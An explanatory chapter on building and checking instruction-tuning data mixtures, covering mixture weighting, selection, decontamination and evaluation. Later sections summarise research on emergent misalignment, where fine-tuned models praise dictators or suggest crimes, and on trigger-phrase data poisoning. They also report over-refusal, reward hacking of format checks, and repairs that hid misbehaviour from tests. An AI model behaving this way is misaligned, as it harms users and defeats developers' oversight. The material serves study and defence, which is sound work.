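Each effect is the change in score when one source replaces an average source. For Qwen3 32B, definitions raised the multi-hop score by 5.3 percentage points, while multi-hop questions lowered the definitions score by 1.2 points. Among the 28 pairs of the eight types, the effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 pairs for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Mistral. They clearly had opposite signs in 3 pairs for Qwen3 32B and 4 for Mistral. A developer who picks sources by their similarity to the target will miss these differences, because similarity is the same in both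 directions.

Critiques hurt performance on multi-hop questions the most, lowering the score by 9.3 to 11.6 points in all six models. Qwen3 32B scored about 20% on these questions without fine-tuning and only 22% after training on all seven other types of data. Leaving out critiques and two of the other types raised its score to 34%. However, across all the targets and models tested, training on the selected mixtures gave scores on the other tasks that were on average 2.4 points lower than training on an equal mixture of all sources.

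These results also complicate the advice to train on as many tasks as possible. Suppose three sources change a target's score by +4, +4 and −5 points. Training on one source changes the score by +1 on average, training on two by +2, and training on all three by +3. The average gain rises with the number of sources, but the best mixture contains only the first two and gains 8 points. Experiments such as FLAN's, in which scores rose as task clusters were added, show that adding tasks helps on average, but not that every task helps.

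Siboni and Rostami tested their estimates by recording predictions before training on new mixtures. In the eight cases where the selected mixture differed from the full one, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for predicting no change. For explanations of causes, they predicted a gain of 2.6 points with Qwen3 32B, but the score fell by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

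The direction of the effects is more certain than their exact size. A program scored the open-ended answers by their similarity to answers from GPT-5-mini, and no person checked them. When the researchers counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest improvements remained, but two others disappeared or reversed. Dropping a harmful source also increases the number of examples from each remaining source.

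All the models had already been instruction-tuned, and the new training used LoRA adapters on a narrow subject. The effects may differ when a developer tunes a base model on millions of general examples. The effects also changed when Siboni and Rostami switched to abstracts about cancer treatment, although that dataset was much smaller.

Combining different kinds of ordinary instruction data can also help or hurt. *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) compared 51 mixtures of programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. One or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and certain combinations of three worked best with larger ones.

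Siboni and Rostami suggest another explanation for that last finding, which is that the average effect of adding a source may change with the amount of data. In that case, the number of tasks has no effect of its own. Jung and Jung also tested their models on the same five tasks they trained on. When the total amount of data is fixed, adding poems means including fewer programs, so some apparent interference may come from a shortage of programming examples.

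### Predicting good shares from small runs

Most developers still set the share of each kind of data by judgement and a few test runs. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the more systematic methods into offline ones, which fix the shares before training, and online ones, which change them during training.

Li and colleagues developed an offline method that estimates how quickly each kind of data reduces the loss:

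1. Train a small run with equal numbers of tokens from each source.
2. For each source, train four more runs with a third, half, twice and three times as much of it, keeping the others fixed.
3. Measure the loss on held-out examples from each source and fit a curve to it.
4. Use the curves to find the shares that should give the lowest total loss at the full size.

Three sources need 13 runs and six need 25. The curve for each source is

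L = C × (N_own + k × N_other^α)^(−β) + E

where L is the loss on that source, N_own is the number of training tokens from it, N_other is the number from all the others, and the remaining letters are fitted numbers. E is the loss that more data can't remove. The exponent β sets how fast the rest shrinks. For instruction-following data, β was 0.051, so doubling the data would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 3.5%. For mathematics it was 0.043, which gives about 2.9%. Because each doubling takes more tokens than the last, the best mixture eventually moves tokens to other sources instead of giving everything to one.

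According to these curves, the best shares also depend on the total amount of data, so a developer can't simply copy the shares from a small run to a large one. The best shares change less as the total grows.

To test the method, Li and colleagues trained four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, mathematics and code. They compared the mixture it predicted with 21 mixtures spread across the possible shares of the three kinds of data, with totals of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The French translation example earlier, with a mean loss of 0.768, has a perplexity of 2.16. On average, the predicted mixture's perplexity was only 0.66% higher than the lowest among the 21.

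The formula poorly describes how sources affect one another, though. Each curve has five parameters fitted to only five measurements, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape. The amount of other data is the same in all five runs, so they can't determine k and α separately. With the values that Li and colleagues report, 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code count for about as much as 340 tokens of instruction-following data. The recommended shares therefore come almost entirely from diminishing returns within each source. As fitted, the formula also can't represent one source harming another.

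Li and colleagues then rebalanced Tülu 3's six skills. These are average scores on six tests of ability:

| Model | Original shares | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Predicted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The predicted shares beat the original ones each time, but equal shares often came close and once did better. The 70-billion-parameter model's average improved only because its HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 68.3. Without that test, the original shares would have the higher average, 64.4 to 62.9. IFEval scores fell by 6 points for the smaller Llama model and 14 for the larger. Li and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted, because the predicted shares required more examples of precise instruction following than Tülu 3 contains, so the training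 repeated the ones it had.

Equal shares did better for Li and colleagues than for Shin and colleagues, probably because the two teams divided the data differently. Li's team split the training equally among six broad skills, while Shin's team split it equally among up to 19 datasets, some very small.

A model with a lower loss isn't always better. When the researchers rebalanced Orca, a collection grouped by data source, the loss on held-out examples did not predict scores on separate tests. The held-out examples need to resemble the tasks the developer cares about.

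The method sometimes recommends surprising mixtures, such as 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical questions for a medical question-answering model. The model trained on this mixture answered 76.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for a model trained on the same amount of purely medical data. The difference is too small to show that the general data helped, but replacing two-thirds of the medical examples with it did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

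Small runs need even less computation if they can use a smaller model. Song and colleagues set Ruyi2's shares by fitting curves to experiments on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, although the largest Ruyi2 model has 14 billion. Li and colleagues doubt that the best shares carry over between models that had different pretraining. Siboni and Rostami provide some evidence that they can carry over within a family. Mixtures chosen from Qwen3 32B's results beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen3 models, by 4.4 points on average. Mixtures chosen separately for each size gained 6.5 points, and choosing them took only 24 runs per model, or about 22 processor-hours in total for the largest.

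### Adjusting the shares during training

DynamixSFT is an online method. It treats each dataset like a slot machine with an unknown payout, a standard way to describe choosing repeatedly among options while still learning which is best. The payout is how much the model currently improves on that dataset. Every 50 updates, the program takes a batch from each dataset and measures how far one training step lowers the loss on it, as a fraction of the loss before the step. It rescales these rewards to run from 0 to 1 and averages them with earlier ones to smooth out chance variation. The new share of dataset k is

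pₖ = (1 − γ) × p⁰ₖ exp(βQₖ) / Σⱼ p⁰ⱼ exp(βQⱼ) + γ/m

Here p⁰ₖ is the dataset's original share, Qₖ is its averaged reward and m is the number of datasets. A larger β makes the shares depend more strongly on the rewards. The last term gives every dataset a minimum share, so the program can detect whether a dataset becomes useful later.

In the earlier example, the letters, programming problems and film reviews had original shares of 1.5%, 9.0% and 89.6%. If their averaged rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, then with β = 4 and γ = 0.3, the settings Shin and colleagues used for their smaller model, the new shares are 34.0%, 29.5% and 36.4%. The reviews still have the largest share, although the model is learning least from them.

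These are average scores on the ten benchmarks:

| Collection and model | Equal shares | Shares proportional to size | DynamixSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 1B | 24.8 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| Tülu 2, 8B | 46.7 | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Tülu 3, 1B | 28.7 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 56.7 | 61.6 | 63.1 |

The gain over proportional shares is between 1.0 and 2.6 points. The scores are averages over three runs that differed little, so the gain is probably not due to chance. Much of the method's success depends on staying close to the original shares. When Shin and colleagues removed p⁰ from the formula, the smaller model's score on Tülu 2 fell from 27.7 to 25.9, lower than with fixed proportional shares.

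The DynamixSFT paper estimates, by calculation rather than measurement, that the method adds 12.7% to the computation needed for training. This figure counts only one forward pass per dataset, in which the model makes predictions without updating its parameters, but elsewhere the paper describes a trial update on each dataset. With 19 datasets, a full training step on each one every 50 updates would add 38%. Even then, DynamixSFT would add much less computation than the other online methods in the paper's comparison, which it estimates add between 139% and 760%.

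### Choosing examples within a source

Once a developer has set the shares, many sources will have more examples than the mixture needs. The developer can pick at random or try to choose the most useful ones.

To select for quality, Liquid AI first had people check a sample from each dataset and rejected some datasets entirely. Several language models then scored the remaining answers for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with different cutoffs for different sources. Further filters removed malformed examples, unhelpful refusals and overused phrases. Such filters can also catch some poisoned examples, though a fluent and accurate one may pass.

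Difficulty is harder to judge from the text alone. Liquid AI had 12 models attempt questions with checkable answers and scored each question by the share that solved it. The company trained another model to predict this score from the prompt so that it could rank the rest of the dataset. It used the ranking to order the data from easy to hard but did not use it to discard examples.

A pilot experiment by Shin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this ordering. They divided each Tülu 2 dataset into thirds according to how high a loss a larger Qwen3 model had on the text, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations:

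| Training data | Average score | Knowledge and reasoning | Code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-loss third | 25.1 | 29.6 | 20.0 |
| Middle third | 25.1 | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Lowest-loss third | 25.6 | 28.5 | 22.3 |
| Middle and lowest thirds | 26.8 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| All, from lowest to highest loss | 25.9 | 29.7 | 21.1 |
| All, from highest to lowest loss | 26.4 | 29.5 | 22.2 |

Training on everything in the usual mixed order gave a score of 26.7. Neither ordering beat that, and starting with the low-loss text did worst. Loss is only a rough measure of difficulty, since an easy question with an unusual answer can also have a high loss. The experiment also suggests that a developer could discard the highest-loss third of this collection without lowering the score much. The highest-loss third was slightly better for knowledge and reasoning and the lowest-loss third for code and mathematics,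 so the best choice of examples depends on the goal.

Selecting for variety avoids filling the training set with examples that teach the same thing. Ranking examples individually can fail to do this, because the top-ranked ones may be near-identical algebra problems. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) addresses this by considering how examples combine. If training on one example improves a model by 2 units, another by 3 and both together by 7, the pair has an extra benefit of 2 units. In the paper's data, examples from different domains often had this extra benefit, while examples from the same domain tended to repeat one another.

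Their method therefore uses test runs to decide how many examples to take from each domain, then ranks the examples within each. They tested it on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with pools of 50,000 to 200,000 examples. Its gains over the starting model were 20% to 54% larger than those of eight other selection methods. For example, if another method raised a score from 50 to 55, a 20% larger gain would raise it to 56.

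A selection method is worth the trouble only if it beats random choice, which takes almost no effort, and not just other methods. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia and colleagues (2024) compared random choice with methods in which a model scores the data without help from a stronger one, using two pools of more than a million examples each. Almost none of these methods clearly beat a random sample of the same size, and variety mattered more than high quality scores. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison and colleagues (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million and found that many recent methods did worse than random choice. One fairly simple method, which compares a language model's internal representations of the candidates with those of sample target tasks, did consistently better than the more complex ones.

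A small set of examples chosen by hand can work very well, as LIMA's did, but hand selection is not feasible for a mixture of several million examples. At that size, removing clearly bad examples and sampling the rest at random is a reasonable starting point and a baseline that any other selection method should outperform.

### Removing duplicates and test questions

Public collections often include the same datasets, so a developer who combines several collections may end up with many copies of one example. An example that appears in three collections gets three times the intended weight, and the model may memorise it.

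Duplicates also distort the capped shares. If 28,000 of the 30,000 film reviews are copies, only 2,000 distinct reviews remain, and the shares become 9.1% for letters, 54.5% for programming problems and 36.4% for reviews. Developers should therefore remove duplicates before they calculate the shares.

Exact copies are easy to find by direct comparison. To find near-copies, a program can break each text into short runs of words and compare the sets. If two prompts each have 10 distinct runs and share 8, they have 12 distinct runs between them, so the overlap is 8/12, or 67%. With millions of examples, comparing every pair would take too long. Liquid AI used a form of MinHash, which gives each text a short numerical signature. Texts with a high overlap tend to have matching signatures, so the program compares only the likely matches.

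These checks, like Self-Instruct's word-overlap filter, miss paraphrases. To find them, Liquid AI converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and removed examples whose embeddings were too close to others. This removed more data than any other filtering step.

A strict cutoff for removing similar examples can discard useful variety. T0 did better on most held-out datasets when it was trained on several prompts per dataset, so different wordings of one task are not always redundant. A developer can keep a few versions of a request and remove the rest.

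Decontamination, the search for test questions in the training data, works in much the same way. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can score well by remembering the answers. Liquid AI searched for runs of words that also appeared in its benchmarks, then used embeddings to find paraphrased questions. Song and colleagues checked Ruyi2's data against benchmarks including GSM8K and HumanEval.

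A short matching run, such as "which of the following statements is", would flag thousands of harmless questions, while a long one would miss a test question after someone had changed a few words. Changed numbers are a particular problem in mathematics. A problem about a baker who sells 12 loaves can become one about a florist who sells 15 roses, with the same steps and a different answer. Whether to remove the reworded problem depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure skill at that kind of problem or the ability to solve unfamiliar ones.

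Synthetic data needs the same checks, because a teacher model trained on a benchmark may reproduce its questions when prompted to write new ones. Many benchmarks also come with official training questions, which developers may legitimately use. Training on these questions raises the score partly because the model learns that benchmark's style of question, so developers should report this training alongside the result.

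## Checking the result and recognising what went wrong

A tuned model can sound better than its base model while making more arithmetic mistakes, inventing more facts or refusing more ordinary requests. Developers therefore run both models on several kinds of test to see what tuning changed.

### Questions with known answers

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers, preferably from tasks that the developer kept out of training. A program marks the answers, and anyone with the model can repeat the test. Accuracy shows whether the model can still solve equations or recall dates, but it gives little information about open-ended writing.

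A model can score low on a task it is able to do. For example, a scoring program that looks for "42" will mark "forty-two" wrong. In an extreme case, Olmo 3 scored zero on GSM8K, mostly because of stray template tokens. It is worth reading a few dozen wrong answers before changing the training data.

### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval tests whether a model meets explicit requirements. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), it has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, such as word limits and keywords. For example, a prompt might ask for a product description of more than 400 words, all in lower case, that uses "kettle" exactly three times. A response that meets the first two requirements but uses the word four times fails the prompt as a whole. IFEval reports both the share of individual requirements met and the share of prompts whose requirements are all met.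 Each rate also has a looser version that allows for slips such as an introductory line before the answer.

Prompts get harder quickly as requirements are added. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will fully satisfy a prompt with three requirements 73% of the time and a prompt with twelve only 28% of the time.

These checks test only form, so 401 words of lower-case nonsense could pass. This weakness matters more when developers also use the checks as a reward in reinforcement learning, because training then reinforces any response that passes. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) is about this problem.

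Most of these tests also centre on English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) points out. *IndicIFEval* (2026) covers 14 Indic languages, partly with translated IFEval prompts that native speakers checked. Translation alone isn't enough, since a rule about capital letters makes no sense in Hindi, whose script has none.

Good results on other tests don't guarantee good results on IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for selecting a small subset of the training data. Several of them improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset still gave better results on IFEval. A developer who checked only the knowledge tests might have discarded examples that the model needed.

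### Judgement by people and models

For open-ended requests, a person or another model usually compares two responses or scores each one. Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-bench, found that GPT-4's judgments matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Model judges are cheap enough to run after every training experiment.

Zheng and colleagues also found that judges could favour the response they saw first, the longer response, or a response from their own model. Running each comparison in both orders deals with the order bias. The length bias is harder to handle, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

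The length effect can be large on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares responses with those of a fixed opponent. Dubois and colleagues (2024) compared a GPT-4 model with its own normal responses and found that it won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. They then fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the two models, the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero estimates the win rate for responses of equal length. With this correction, the win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

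The correction adjusts for length but not for other features of style, such as headings, lists and a confident tone. Models that imitate a teacher's style can therefore score higher without becoming more accurate. Judges can also miss errors that a program would catch, as GPT-4o did with the LIMA-trained model's mathematics.

### Which tests still separate models

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, an open model of moderate size, scored 87.7 after SFT alone. The test is still useful for small models and for detecting damage from further tuning. *SEIF* (2026) and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describe several harder tests:

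| Test | How it differs from IFEval |
|---|---|
| IFBench | 58 types of requirement, meant to be unfamiliar to the model |
| FollowBench | Adds requirements one at a time, including style and situation, with a model as judge |
| Multi-IF | Several turns and several languages |
| AgentIF | 707 instructions from real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements |

When IFBench appeared in 2025, leading models scored below 50%. Later that year the Allen Institute for AI extended the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think, and the model gained about 4 points on IFEval and more than 20 on IFBench. A model can overfit to IFEval's 25 types of requirement, so IFBench probably better predicts how it will handle an unusual one.

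Pairwise comparisons have no fixed ceiling, because developers can replace the opponent with a stronger model. They are probably the best way to distinguish between strong models on writing and advice, if the developer controls for length and checks facts separately. For a product with a particular purpose, a few hundred requests from its own users are often more informative than any public test.

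### Lost abilities

The clearest sign of lost ability is a drop in scores on tests that the base model could do. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", because the training that improves the model's behaviour also gives worse results to users who need those abilities.

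The losses appeared during reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers to customers' prompts and gave the model no reason to preserve anything else. The remedy was to keep training on pretraining text at the same time. The full objective was:

average adjusted reward + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

The adjusted reward is the reward model's score minus the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Adding this text reduced the drops in performance on every dataset, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. The contractors' preferences hardly changed.

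Increasing the penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. Measuring the penalty against GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, which had already moved away from GPT-3, gave similar results. Training on pretraining text seems to protect abilities better than penalising change in general.

SFT can cause similar losses, and developers can mix in general text or earlier instruction data there too. They can also lower the learning rate or use LoRA. Before trying any of these, they should check that the template and mask are correct.

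### A worked diagnosis

A drop may affect only one format of prompt. In *AutoIndexer*, Ishida, Luong and colleagues (2026) at the software company Autodesk fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with LoRA to make a model that can go back and edit its earlier output. For comparison, they trained an ordinary version of Qwen3 on the same instruction data.

The first mixture drew on eight collections of general and programming instructions, including Alpaca and Dolly. After the model was trained on instruction sources alone, its scores fell on tests such as GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Both tests put several solved examples and the real question into a single user turn, but the training sources contained only single instructions without solved examples.

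The team devoted about 17% of the final mixture to fixing this. Roughly 9% consisted of prompts that included as many solved examples as the tests use, which is five for GSM8K and three for MBPP. Another 7% was ordinary web text and Python code, with the loss computed on every token. These figures are approximate because the published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

These are scores after training on the final mixture:

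| Test | Solved examples in prompt | Original Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 after tuning | AutoIndexer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 87.0 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| MBPP | 3 | 67.4 | 7.6 | 64.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0 | 83.5 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0 | 42.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 |

The ordinary model's MBPP score suggests that the repair was not reliable. The model solved 73.2% of HumanEval's programming problems without solved examples in the prompt, so it could still program. More likely, it mishandled the packed prompts or wrote answers that the scoring program could not use. Ishida and colleagues do not explain the score, but they suggest that the remaining losses in mathematics and code arose because the original Qwen3's training included reinforcement learning with checkable answers and theirs did not.

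Without published scores from before the repair, readers can't tell how much it helped. The added prompts matched the tests in form and number of examples, so a recovery on those tests might not extend to other few-shot prompts. A developer could check this by testing with two or eight solved examples instead, or on a different task.

The diagnosis is plausible, since removing few-shot prompts from Flan 2022 also lowered few-shot scores. Comparing zero-shot and few-shot results on the same task is a quick way to find this fault, and including a small share of few-shot examples from the start may prevent it.

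### Invented facts

Instruction tuning can reduce how often a model makes up information. On customers' tasks that required the model to use only the supplied text, such as summarisation, InstructGPT added unsupported information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This difference includes the effect of reinforcement learning, and it was measured only on tasks where the prompt contained the facts.

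Questions that the model has to answer from memory carry a different risk. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them. They fine-tuned it on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of facts it did not seem to know. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, it became less accurate about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided most of this loss, because at that point the model had mainly learned the familiar examples.

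The likely cause is a mismatch that OpenAI described in ChatGPT's training, between the facts in a response and the model's own knowledge. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that tuned models tended to answer unfamiliar questions the way their training data had answered unfamiliar examples. Models made up confident answers if those examples had confident answers, and were more likely to say "I don't know" if that was the target. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found that, even when the facts had appeared in the pretraining text, models tuned on obscure facts were less accurate than models tuned on well-known ones.

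Developers can test for unfamiliar facts before training by asking the base model each factual question several times. If it never answers correctly, they can drop the example, put the source text into the prompt, or change the response to an admission of uncertainty. They have to repeat the test for each base model, since a fact familiar to one may be new to another.

### Refusing harmless requests

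Some models refuse harmless requests because of one alarming word. A user who asks how to kill weeds may get a warning about violence. The usual cause is safety data in which every dangerous-sounding prompt is paired with a refusal, so the model can fit the data without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Röttger and colleagues (2023) built XSTest to measure how often models refuse safe prompts. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 that are unsafe. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, refused outright 38% of the safe ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples made models much less harmful, but that adding too many made them refuse safe prompts.

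A developer has to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. In a milder case, InstructGPT's SFT model was the least toxic of the models that Ouyang and colleagues compared, but people liked its continuations least. The researchers suspected that many were very short or broken.

The remedy is to train on contrasting pairs, such as a refusal to help poison a neighbour's dog and a helpful answer about which houseplants are poisonous to dogs. The model then has to use the rest of the request to decide whether to refuse.

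Excessive hedging has a similar cause. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their guidelines contributed, because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain answers.

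### Less varied output

Tests that collect one response per prompt cannot detect a lack of variety. Each response may be good, but a user who asks for a story ten times may get ten stories with the same opening and heroine. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and over 90% of the responses were among the same 25 jokes.

SFT can make a model's output less varied when each prompt has a single target and the model sees it many times. Preference training can narrow the output further by favouring the highest-scoring responses. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLHF produced substantially less varied output than those trained with SFT alone, although they handled unfamiliar inputs better.

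To detect a lack of variety, developers can sample 50 responses to one prompt and count how many differ in substance. To increase variety, they can train on several good responses to each prompt, use fewer epochs, or draw examples from more writers and teacher models. Sampling with more randomness also helps, but it makes every kind of mistake more likely. Less variety may be an advantage for a calculator or a form-filling assistant.

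### When a narrow fault spreads

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a failure that ordinary tests would probably have missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose responses contained security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or gave dangerous advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

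In the standard scoring method, a model judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

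In the most informative control, users requested nearly the same code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the responses matters more than the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect outside programming in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss them.

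The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. It became measurable in mixtures of good and bad data when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. It was easy to reverse. After the insecure-code training, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%.

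Later replications confirm that the effect is real in some models, but its size varies enormously. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training subject. For each behaviour they calculated

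shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 10% to 55% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed. The Qwen result may partly reflect its design, because LoRA changed the attention layers in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on ordinary tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

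The original eight questions can miss a lot of misaligned behaviour. The eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions after tuning on insecure code, but discrimination rose on the new test. Among pairs of tuned models with identical rates on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so small differences between models may not reappear if the training is repeated.

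The scoring method has drawn sharper criticism. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of responses with different judges and slightly different rules at the cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% of the time after training on crude toilet humour. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning on unusual text, which can make a model forget part of its earlier training. Researchers need to compare a low reported rate with the rate from such data before attributing it to bad intentions in the examples.

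The educational control has not always produced less misalignment than the insecure code, either. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities did show the expected difference at the first update, but both datasets moved the model in the same direction.

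### Two explanations

According to the persona account, the base model has learned from pretraining text to write as many kinds of character. A malicious or careless character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which then influences answers on every subject. Wang and colleagues looked for features (recurring patterns in GPT-4o's internal states) that became more active after tuning. One was typically active in text spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the tuned models reduced misalignment.

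*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. When Nadaf blocked a small set of persona-related directions in the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that these directions control only how that behaviour spreads.

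Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona account explains too little. They measured how close each test prompt was to the bad training data in the original model's internal representation. Tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts that were closer to this data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to act maliciously did not show this pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal states before tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards.

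The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual prompts are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Their experiment with formats is more convincing. When they rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A general change of character should not depend so heavily on format.

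They also extracted a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. But the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, so datasets may strengthen related features only when they share a format. Both explanations may be partly right. Persona features may produce the behaviour, and similarity to the training data may determine where it appears.

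The most useful check for a developer is to train a second model on the same prompts with good responses, then give both models questions on unrelated subjects. Correcting the bad examples and training briefly on good ones often repairs the model. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some remedies only hid the problem, so the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts. The developer should therefore also test the repaired model on prompts that resemble the bad training data in subject and format.

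## What people who contribute data can do to the model, and what limits them

A few hundred safe responses can make a model much less harmful, and a small amount of bad data can also have a large effect. A poisoned example is a training example that someone supplies to change the model's behaviour without the developer's knowledge. Many attacks tie the change to a trigger phrase, so the model misbehaves when a prompt contains the phrase but otherwise passes the developer's tests.

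### Who can add or change examples

Organisations typically get instruction data from crowdworkers and open communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this data is hard to vet. Six groups can affect what ends up in training:

| Group | What they can change | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset authors | Inputs and answers | Their own quality checks, sometimes peer review of a paper |
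| Volunteers | Tasks, templates and conversations | Comments and ratings from other volunteers |
| Contractors | Responses and rankings | A screening test, written guidelines and spot checks |
| Users whose prompts the developer keeps | Prompts, and indirectly a model's replies | Automatic filters for duplicates, personal details and toxic text |
| Hosts of shared datasets | The file that the developer downloads | Little, unless the developer compares versions |
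| Suppliers of teacher models | Responses | Answer checks and filters |

A developer who reuses a published dataset mostly relies on whatever checking its authors did. Flan 2022 has about 15 million examples, and reading them at ten seconds each, eight hours a day, would take one person more than 14 years.

Volunteer projects such as Super-NaturalInstructions, which accepted tasks from anyone, rely mostly on contributors to check one another's work. These checks are better at catching careless mistakes than a deliberate pattern spread over many items.

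Contractors face more scrutiny, but OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT measured judgement and writing, not intent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor workforce, and say the feasibility of this is less studied than that of planting text on the public web.

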